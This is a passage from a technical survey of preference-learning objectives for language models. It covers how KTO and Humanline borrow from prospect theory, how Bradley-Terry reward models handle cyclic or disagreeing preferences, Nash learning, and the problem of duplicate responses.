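The students overpaid for small chances of winning and for insurance against unlikely losses. They avoided risk when a gain was likely and took risks to escape a likely loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

The value function and the decision weights both affect prospect theory's predictions. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100, which has an expected value of $60. With Tversky and Kahneman's median value function and undistorted probabilities, the gamble is worth about $30. Adding the decision weights reduces that to about $2.

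### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, carried the value function over to language models. They first defined a family of training objectives, which they call human-aware losses or HALOs. The outcome is the implicit reward from the first section, the log-ratio $\rho_\pi(x,y)$ times a scaling factor $l(y)$. A loss belongs to the family if we can write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\big(r_\pi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r_\pi(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C, \qquad r_\pi(x,y) = l(y)\,\rho_\pi(x,y).$$

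The reference point is the average implicit reward over some distribution $Q$ of other responses. The value function $v$ must never decrease, the coefficient $a$ must not be zero, and $C$ is a constant that depends only on the dataset. Only $Q$ may depend on the policy or the reference policy.

DPO fits this definition. The outcome is the preferred response $y_w$, and $Q$ puts all its weight on the rejected response $y_l$. With $l = \beta$, $v(z) = \log \sigma(z)$, $a = -1$ and $C = 0$, the expression is exactly the DPO loss from the first section. Read this way, DPO describes a person who judges each preferred response as a gain or loss relative to the rejected one. This person is loss-averse, because $\log \sigma$ is steeper below zero than above it. Moving from 0 to −1 lowers the value by 0.62, while moving from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.38.

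The definition excludes some methods, such as ordinary supervised training on good responses. If the policy equals the reference policy, every log-ratio is zero, so a human-aware loss must take the same value whatever that shared policy is. The supervised loss instead depends on how probable the good responses are. But the definition includes very little of prospect theory's psychology. It requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, and a straight line counts as a value function.

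Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether human-aware losses outperform other methods, using seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They compared two human-aware losses, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two methods outside the family. The human-aware losses did as well or better at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Because the four methods also differ in many other ways, we can't conclude from this comparison that the properties that define human-aware losses caused the gap.

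### The KTO loss, term by term

KTO is a human-aware loss for single responses that someone has marked desirable or undesirable. Its outcome is the plain log-ratio $\rho_\pi(x,y)$. A value of 5 means the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference policy to write the response.

The reference point $z_0$ is the average log-ratio over responses the policy would write, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. KTO therefore compares a response's log-ratio with this average, rather than with the log-ratio of one rejected alternative as DPO does.

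Drawing fresh responses from the policy would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ from the training batch. They match each prompt with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios and replace a negative average with zero:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_\pi(x_i, y_{i+1})\Big), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1.$$

In a batch of three, KTO might pair the question about the sky with an answer about cooking, the cooking question with an answer about tax, and the tax question with the answer about the sky. If the log-ratios are 4, −1 and 3, the estimate is their average, 2, and all three examples use it. The estimate is biased because the policy would hardly ever respond to a question about the sky with an answer about cooking. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correct pairings because people often picked those responses for being unusually good or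 bad. They also argue that people's own reference points would be biased towards responses they had recently judged.

The value function is logistic, because the exponent in Tversky and Kahneman's formula makes training numerically unstable. The loss for one example is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{desirable:} \quad & \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_\pi(x,y) - z_0)\big)\big] \\
\text{undesirable:} \quad & \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho_\pi(x,y))\big)\big].
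\end{aligned}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. The number $\beta$, usually 0.1, sets how quickly the value function flattens. In DPO, $\beta$ comes from the KL penalty. KTO introduces it as part of the value function, though in practice it has a similar effect on how far the policy drifts.

The short, correct answer about the sky is marked desirable and has a log-ratio of 5. With $z_0 = 2$ and both weights at 1, it lies 3 above the reference point, and its loss is $1 - \sigma(0.3) = 0.43$. The friendly but wrong answer is marked undesirable and has a log-ratio of −3. It lies 5 below the reference point, and its loss is $1 - \sigma(0.5) = 0.38$. Training lowers both losses by making the correct answer more likely and the wrong one less likely.

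The reference point $z_0$ is meant to discourage crude changes to the policy. Suppose an update makes every answer more cheerful, raising both the log-ratio of a desirable response and $z_0$ by 3. The loss stays the same. This check is indirect because the gradient treats $z_0$ as a fixed number, so training does not directly lower $z_0$. The reference point only affects how much each example changes the policy.

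### Very easy and very hard examples

The size of that push follows from the slope of the logistic curve. For a desirable response, one step of training raises $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ in proportion to

$$\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1 - \sigma(u)\big), \qquad u = \beta(\rho_\pi(x,y) - z_0).$$

The gradient for an undesirable response has the same formula, but with $\lambda_U$ and the opposite direction. The product $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ is largest at the reference point and approaches zero far from it on either side. In DPO, the corresponding factor is $1 - \sigma(u)$, where $u$ is instead the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response.

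| $u$ | KTO, desirable response | DPO, preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Once the policy has clearly learned an example, both DPO and KTO stop updating on it. On examples the policy gets badly wrong, DPO makes its largest updates and KTO makes almost none. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value of −6 means that the log-ratio is 60 below the reference point, or an average of 0.2 per token over a 300-token response.

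Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, since a response labelled desirable may have the wrong label if the policy has great difficulty learning it. But the response may also be a correct example of something hard, which the policy would then fail to learn. They suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce that risk.

KTO also differs from Bradley-Terry in how it responds to a constant added to all the scores for a prompt. The constant has no effect on Bradley-Terry probabilities, but Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it changes the values in a logistic value function. Two sets of scores can therefore predict the same preferences but imply different levels of satisfaction. The proof holds the reference point fixed. If the reference point were the average score for that prompt, it would shift by the same constant, and the values would not change.

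### How much prospect theory is left?

| Ingredient | Tversky and Kahneman | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A sum of money in a gamble | The log-ratio of a response's probabilities |
| Reference point | The current position | An estimate of the KL divergence |
| Value curve | A power of 0.88 | Logistic |
| Loss aversion | 2.25 | None by default |
| Decision weights | Overweight unlikely extremes | None |

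KTO departs most from prospect theory in what it treats as the outcome, which is how much more likely the policy is to write a response than the reference policy was. A rater reading the response doesn't know this. The rater also faces no gamble, because the response is already on the screen. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from the way people perceive the quality of text. They leave out decision weights, arguing that people never see the full distribution of a model's responses.

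KTO's logistic curve is S-shaped like Tversky and Kahneman's, but it flattens far more. Between a gain of 10 and a gain of 80, the slope of Tversky and Kahneman's curve falls by 22%, while the slope of KTO's curve with $\beta = 0.1$ falls by 99.8%. KTO's tolerance of wrong labels depends on this flattening, so it comes from the choice of a logistic function much more than from the measurements of human behaviour.

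Loss aversion fares worst. Both weights are 1 by default, which makes the curve symmetric. When the data contain $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_U n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, this means setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. After correcting for the imbalance, the recommendation gives gains at least as much weight as losses, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that people give losses more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. They suggest that the opposite weighting may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

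Prospect theory applies $\lambda$ to any outcome below the reference point. KTO instead sets the weight by the response's label, so a desirable response gets $\lambda_D$ even while its log-ratio is below $z_0$. The two schemes match only if training ends with every desirable response above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

Weights of this kind have a clearer meaning when the labels concern safety. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts KTO's loss to control tasks in which short stretches of behaviour are labelled safe or unsafe. One setting fixes the total weight of the safe examples relative to the unsafe ones. Lowering it makes the policy more cautious, whether or not the labellers were loss-averse.

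### Changing one part at a time

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO's design by removing or replacing its parts. They trained each variant from a supervised version of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, for one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
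| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Concave value function, $\log \sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Undesirable examples count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable examples count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The shape of the value function matters more than the reference point. Fixing $z_0$ at zero lowers the score by about four points on each test, while using the concave curve lowers the scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points. DPO uses the same concave curve, and the resulting scores are close to its 40.0 and 44.1. The linear version keeps updating the policy on every example, however far the policy has already moved, and its BBH score collapses. It still meets the definition of a human-aware loss, so meeting that definition doesn't guarantee a usable method.

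These results support an S-shaped curve but not loss aversion. The concave curve, which is steeper for losses than for gains, did worse. Counting undesirable examples double, the setting closest to Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, lowered the BBH score by 22 points. The results also give little support for favouring gains, since a desirable weight of 1.33, inside the recommended range, scored 45.4 on BBH, while a weight of 0.75, outside it, scored 50.6.

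Standard KTO compared less favorably on other tests. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, it scored 31.2, below both the concave version (36.6) and the model before preference training (36.3). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the versions with different value functions or no reference point all scored within 1.3 points of each other.

The variants also differ in the size of their updates. At the reference point, the slope is 0.25 for the logistic curve, 0.5 for the concave one and 1 for the straight line. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally used one learning rate for all methods, and their optimizer rescales updates, which removes part of this difference. Some of the gap in results between the curves could still come from step size, and testing this would require a separate search for each curve's best learning rate.

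### Restoring probability weighting

KTO dropped the half of prospect theory that deals with probabilities, and *Humanline* puts it back. Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why online training, in which the policy keeps writing new responses, usually beats offline training on a fixed dataset. Their answer is that training works best when responses appear as often as people believe the policy would write them. They prove that the error in estimated human utility is at most

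$$\max|v| \cdot \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)},$$

where $\omega$ is the perceived distribution of outcomes and $Q$ is the distribution in the training data. The policy's own responses should be closer to the perceived distribution than another model's responses are, though still not identical to it.

The next step is to select training data so that they match human perception. The derivation runs as follows:

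1. Any one long response has a tiny probability $p$. If responses with more extreme outcomes are rarer still, its decision weight is roughly $p^\gamma$.
2. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so $p^\gamma$ is a product as well, and we can accept or reject tokens one at a time.
3. A token is rejected if the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy falls below a random threshold. The threshold is a constant times a draw from a Beta distribution with parameters $\gamma$ and 1.
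4. Liu and colleagues add a mirror-image rule for ratios that are too high. Rejected tokens stay in the text but have no effect on the update.

PPO divides each token's probability by its probability under an earlier version of the policy, and clipping limits the reward for pushing this ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. In their main theorem, Liu and colleagues prove that the clipped term is a special case of their selection rule. As the randomness in the thresholds shrinks to zero, the rule keeps exactly the tokens whose ratio lies within fixed limits.

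The theorem establishes a weaker link to human psychology than its wording suggests. The human parameter $\gamma$ enters through a Beta distribution whose parameters are at most 1. The derivation reaches clipping only by letting both parameters grow without limit, which removes $\gamma$ from the result. Clipping therefore belongs to the same mathematical family as the human weighting curve, but the clipping limits don't come from any measurement of people. The first step of the derivation is also more plausible for exceptional responses than for typical ones, which have plenty of probability on either side.

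The practical method, a "humanline variant", changes an existing loss in two ways. It regularly updates the reference policy to the policy from the previous step, and it clips each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. Liu and colleagues applied it to DPO, KTO and GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. They trained Llama 3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length.

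| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

Offline training with humanline matched online training for all three losses, and for GRPO it was more than six times as fast. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics and collected new responses 64 times less often than usual. With humanline, the model still matched the online model's accuracy of 59.3%.

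The match is less close without the length correction. KTO's raw win rate rose only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% online. The match also depends on which model wrote the responses. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with DPO, humanline reached 67.5% on responses from a smaller Gemma model but 56.3% on responses from Llama. Online training reached 66.5%.

Most of the improvement came from updating the reference policy, and clipping closed the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues justify the updates by saying that people's standards shift as the policy improves, which is an idea about reference points. So the experiments show that the recipe works, but they are weak evidence that it works because people distort probabilities. Liu and colleagues also assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary outcomes, because there are too many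 possible texts to measure the distortion directly.

### Prospect theory as a model of the choice

Prospect theory can also be used as Tversky and Kahneman used it, to model how a person chooses. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that move among pedestrians. A person compares two actions, each of which could end in several ways. The paper keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but scores each action by combining its possible outcomes using prospect theory's value function and decision weights instead of expected utility.

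Leaving out the decision weights can distort the learned reward. Under the weighting formula that Tung and colleagues use, with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter for losses, a person treats a 1% chance of a collision as 5.7%. A model that assumes expected utility would account for the person's caution by making the collision penalty almost six times its true size. The learned reward would then penalize a 50% chance of a collision far too heavily, since the person treats that chance as 46%.

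Tung and colleagues tested this with simulated users. For each action, they ran 50 simulations of how pedestrians might respond and generated preferences from either expected utility or prospect theory. When the users followed prospect theory, a learner that estimated the reward and the risk parameters together chose better actions in new scenes than one that assumed expected utility. When the users followed expected utility, the learner that assumed it did better, because the risk parameters only made learning harder. The experiment can't show which assumption fits people, since no human took part.

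Prospect theory's decision weights apply only when outcomes are uncertain. Someone comparing two finished answers can see both in full, so there are no probabilities for the weights to adjust. The weights could matter if people judged an agent's plan before knowing how it would turn out.

### How robust is loss aversion?

One of Tung and colleagues' simulated users has a loss aversion of 2.25, the median from those 25 students. Later research supports a somewhat lower average, and researchers disagree about whether a single number exists. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. That interval excludes 2.25 but is still well above 1, the value for someone who weighs gains and losses equally.

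Critics question what such estimates measure. Collins, in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, quotes the psychologist Eldad Yechiam, who observes that the 1979 paper argued strongly for loss aversion without reporting any experiments on it. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, reran the tasks of an earlier study that had found loss aversion even for small sums. They got the same result with the original design, then removed features that treated losses and gains differently, such as unequal amounts and a list of losses in increasing order. Across five studies with 2,001 participants, loss aversion for small amounts disappeared. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a replication database, records the outcome as mixed.

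The way researchers ask the question also affects their estimates of other parts of the theory. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) gathered 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers. On average, people showed diminishing sensitivity to both outcomes and probabilities. But different procedures for measuring the same attitude gave systematically different answers, which should not happen if the parameters describe stable traits.

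Loss aversion might also reflect a person's circumstances. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an artificial agent that values gains and losses equally but can enter a state it can't recover from, such as bankruptcy. Because a loss brings the agent closer to ruin, its best strategy gives losses more weight than equal gains. In one setting, the loss-aversion ratio settles at about 2.23. Chen doesn't claim that this explains human behaviour, but the result shows that a ratio near 2 can arise without a built-in dislike of losses.

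This dispute has little bearing on KTO, because its default weights contain no loss aversion and its benchmark scores don't depend on the psychology being right. It matters much more for models like that of Tung and colleagues, where a wrong value of $\lambda$ leads to a wrong reward. Their learner estimates $\lambda$ from each user's choices, which is safer than using the value of 2.25 from a study of gambles.

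## What is lost when conflicting or cyclic preferences are fitted with one score?

A Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, so it must get at least part of any preference cycle wrong. When annotators disagree but their preferences don't form a cycle, the model ranks responses by average win rate. That ranking can differ from a ranking by majority choice or by average benefit to users, and it can change when a duplicate response is added to the data.

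### What Bradley-Terry does to a cycle

Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

Write $p_{ij}$ for the share of annotators who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and suppose every pair appears equally often in the data. Setting the derivative of the average Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every response $i$,

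$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}.$$

At the best fit, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. In the cycle, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, for a total of 1. Equal scores predict one half against each rival, which gives the same total. Because the loss is convex, unequal scores fit worse. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and it would do the same if the majorities were 99% instead of 67%. Fitting Plackett-Luce to the full rankings also gives equal scores, because the data are symmetric between the three responses.

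*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures the conflict by adding the log-odds around the loop. The sum is zero whenever Bradley-Terry holds. In this cycle each of the three log-odds is $\log 2$, so the sum is about 2.08.

A single score per response can't represent cyclic majority preferences, even if we drop the Bradley-Terry formula and require only that the response most people prefer in each pair scores higher. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple of responses is enough.

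### Replacing the score with a vector

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a vector instead of a score. In the smallest version of their general preference embedding model, response $i$ has two coordinates, $v_i = (a_i, b_i)$, and the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$\langle R v_i, v_j \rangle = a_i b_j - b_i a_j, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

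The matrix $R$ rotates a vector by 90 degrees. It is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the result. The probabilities of $i$ beating $j$ and $j$ beating $i$ therefore add up to 1.

Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every response has the same second coordinate. With $v_i = (r_i, c)$, the log-odds become $c(r_i - r_j)$. We can represent a cycle by placing the responses around a circle instead. For vectors of length 1 at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the log-odds are $\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$. If A, B and C sit at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Shortening the vectors to length 0.89 lowers each win rate to two thirds.

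Larger versions add more pairs of coordinates and sum their contributions. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with $2k$ coordinates can reproduce any table of log-odds between $k$ responses, however many cycles it contains. But the theorem covers a fixed list of responses and allows the vectors to grow with the list, so it doesn't show that a network can learn good vectors for new responses. Zhang and colleagues trained models with two to eight coordinates.

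A network that reads both responses at once can also represent any cycle, but it must run once for every pair. Comparing 100 responses this way takes 4,950 runs, while the embedding model takes 100, the same as a reward model.

Small embeddings can fail on a mixture of order and cycles. Suppose a fourth response beats A, B and C, which still form a cycle. With two coordinates this is impossible. Every response that loses to the fourth must lie within the half-circle ahead of it, and responses within a half-circle beat one another in a consistent order. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more coordinates solve this case, but that for any fixed number of coordinates some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their repair adds an ordinary score difference to the vector term:

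$$\text{log-odds}(i \succ j) = r_i - r_j + v_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

where $W$ is skew-symmetric. A response can then beat every member of a cycle simply by having a high enough score $r_i$.

Zhang and colleagues tested their embedding model on four sets of artificial preference cycles. They built the cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. Each set contained between 216 and 363 examples. With the same two-billion-parameter base model, the embedding model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in every set, while Bradley-Terry predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%.

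Scores can put at most two of the three preferences in a cycle in the right direction, so the maximum accuracy is 67% if the test includes all three. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results came within six percentage points of that maximum, though Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing. The experiment confirms that the embedding model can learn cycles. The cycles came from switching criteria, so the experiment gives no evidence about how often people produce them.

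### A training goal without a score

If no score exists, "produce responses with high scores" no longer makes sense as a goal. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace it with a contest between two policies. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to a response from $\pi'$. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

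The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the symmetric cycle, this policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each. A policy that always produced A would lose two thirds of its contests with one that always produced C.

In an example from the paper, three types of people compare three responses. Each type has a strong preference about one pair and is indifferent about the other two pairs. Type 1 prefers the second response to the first, type 2 prefers the first to the third, and type 3 prefers the third to the second. If type 1 makes up 31.3% of the population and the other types 34.3% each, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3%. Bradley-Terry gives the first response a slightly higher score than the others, so a policy that only maximises reward always writes that one. If type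 1 were slightly more common than the other types, the same policy would always write the second response.

This contrast depends on having no KL penalty. The scores in the example are about 0.02, −0.02 and 0. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, a policy trained with ordinary RLHF would produce them 40%, 27% and 33% of the time.

Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty to the contest and prove that it then has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches it in repeated steps:

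1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities, $\tilde\pi_t \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
2. Measure how often each response beats the blend.
3. Multiply each response's probability under the blend by $\exp(\eta \times \text{win rate})$ and rescale.

With a suitable schedule of step sizes, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ after $T$ steps. For $\beta = 0.1$, it takes about 8,000 steps to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1. The proof assumes exact updates to a list of probabilities, and training a large network only approximates those updates.

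On a summarisation task, a large language model judge preferred the best Nash-MD policy to an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues say this doesn't establish an advantage, because the two policies learned from different models of the same preferences.

Liu and colleagues show that the unpenalised equilibrium consists of a single response exactly when that response beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner). Otherwise it mixes several responses. Mixing, which they present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only where majorities conflict. If 60% of people prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the equilibrium policy always produces A. With Bradley-Terry scores, $\beta = 1$ and an even reference policy, the trained policy produces B 40% of the time, matching the minority's share.

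### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues simulated all the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of these divisions produced a cycle. They also proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Neither result comes from a survey of annotators.

Suppose three annotators each rank the responses at random. The majority preferences among any three responses form a cycle only if the annotators' rankings of them are the three rotations of one order, which happens in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. If 30 responses are divided into ten separate triples, the chance that at least one triple forms a cycle is $1 - (17/18)^{10}$, or 44%. With 300 responses, which make 100 triples, the chance is about 99.7%.

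The theorem extends this to any fixed number of annotators from three upwards, and to responses of unequal quality. Each annotator's ranking follows what Liu and colleagues call the Luce model, whose formula is the same as Plackett-Luce. If the worths of the responses stay within fixed limits, the probability of at least one cycle among $n$ responses is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where the constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

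Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, but their result supports a narrower conclusion. A single cycle among the roughly 4.5 million triples in 300 responses is enough to satisfy the theorem, so a reward model could still order nearly all of the pairs correctly. The cycles also occur in the majority votes of a small panel. If rankings follow Plackett-Luce, the win rates in the whole population follow Bradley-Terry exactly and contain no cycles, so for a fixed list of responses with unequal worths, a large enough panel would recover the right order.

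None of this work measures how often cycles occur when people or AI judges compare ordinary responses. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study that found cyclic preferences in real data, but they give no rate for language models. Most preference datasets can't be used to estimate one, because they contain only two responses to each prompt and a cycle needs at least three.

A raw count of cycles can also overstate how often preferences are cyclic. A judge who sees no difference between three responses and flips a coin for each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A useful test would collect several judgments of every pair in a triple and check whether cycles run in one direction more often than the other.

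### Disagreement without a cycle

A single score can misrepresent preferences even when they contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
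| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most people rank A first, but Bradley-Terry gives B the highest score. It predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. B's unanimous wins over C raise its score, which also raises the predicted share of people who prefer B to A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds in general. With unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit always ranks responses by average win rate. This follows from the equation at the start of this section, because a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, and predicted wins must equal actual wins. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*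 (2026), every preference-learning objective similarly defines an implicit rule for making collective decisions.

Social choice theory, the study of such rules, judges them by axioms. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider four:

| Axiom | What the rule must do |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Rank one response above another if everyone who compared them prefers it |
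| Majority consistency | Put a response first if more than half of people rank it first |
| Pairwise majority consistency | Return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists |
| Condorcet consistency | Put a response first if it beats every other by majority |

The example with A, B and C violates the last three at once. Whether ranking B above A is a mistake depends on how strongly people feel. If each step in a ranking is worth one point, B has an average value of 1.4 and A has 1.2, so B is a sensible compromise. If A's supporters see almost no difference between B and C, A has the higher average value, even though the comparisons are identical.

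Ranking by average win rate also rewards dishonesty. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls from 70% to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first.

### When average win rate reverses average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Should it mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States? The following utilities are invented for illustration:

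| | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average utility | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Discuss something else | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out. Bradley-Terry therefore scores mentioning it 1.39 lower, and a policy trained on that reward learns to omit the grant.

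The cause is hidden context, which Siththaranjan and colleagues define as anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input, in this case the student's income. They show that the average win rate replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among that person's utilities for all the responses. A low-income student's utility of 10 and a high-income student's utility of 1 therefore count the same, because each belongs to the better of two responses for that student.

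The fit ranks responses by average utility if hidden context acts like ordinary noise, meaning that each response's departures from its average utility are independent draws from one well-behaved distribution. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone don't always determine which response has the higher average utility, so no algorithm can remove the problem in general.

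Researchers measure this loss by distortion, the highest average utility of any available response divided by the average utility of the chosen one. In the grant example, it is 2.0/0.8, or 2.5. If the grant were worth 100 to low-income students instead of 10, the comparisons would stay the same but the distortion would rise to 25, so distortion has no upper bound.

Noisy judgments put a limit on distortion because they reveal some of the strength of people's preferences. Suppose each annotator follows Bradley-Terry with their own scores, and utilities run from 0 to $R$ in the same units. An annotator who favours a response by $g$ adds $\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ to its lead in the pooled vote. For small gaps this is about $g/4$, but it levels off just below a half. A pooled choice between two responses therefore undercounts the strongest preferences, relative to the weakest, by a factor of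 at most

$$\frac{R/4}{\sigma(R) - 1/2},$$

and its distortion can't exceed that number. The bound is 1.08 for $R = 1$ and 5.0 for $R = 10$.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't indicate which instruction applied. The "jailbreak rate" is how often a model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm.

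| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average value | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, pessimistic value | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic version scores each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so a response rated badly in half the data gets a low value. Its jailbreak rate was nearly half that of the single-score model, but its accuracy was two points lower. Using the average of the same distribution did worse than a single score, so the gain came from penalizing disputed responses. That penalty is useful for safety, but in the grant example it could count against any advice that people disagree about.

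### Duplicate responses

An option's average win rate depends on which other options are in the data. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 85% of the time. The average win rates are 60% for A, 62.5% for B and 27.5% for C, so B gets the highest score. If we add an exact copy of A, which ties with A and has the same results against B and C, A's average falls to 56.7% and B's to 55%. A now scores higher than B, although the preferences among A, B and C are unchanged.

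*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard Bradley-Terry fit has this weakness for near-copies as well as exact copies. This matters because language models, which often repeat themselves, generate most of the responses in preference data.

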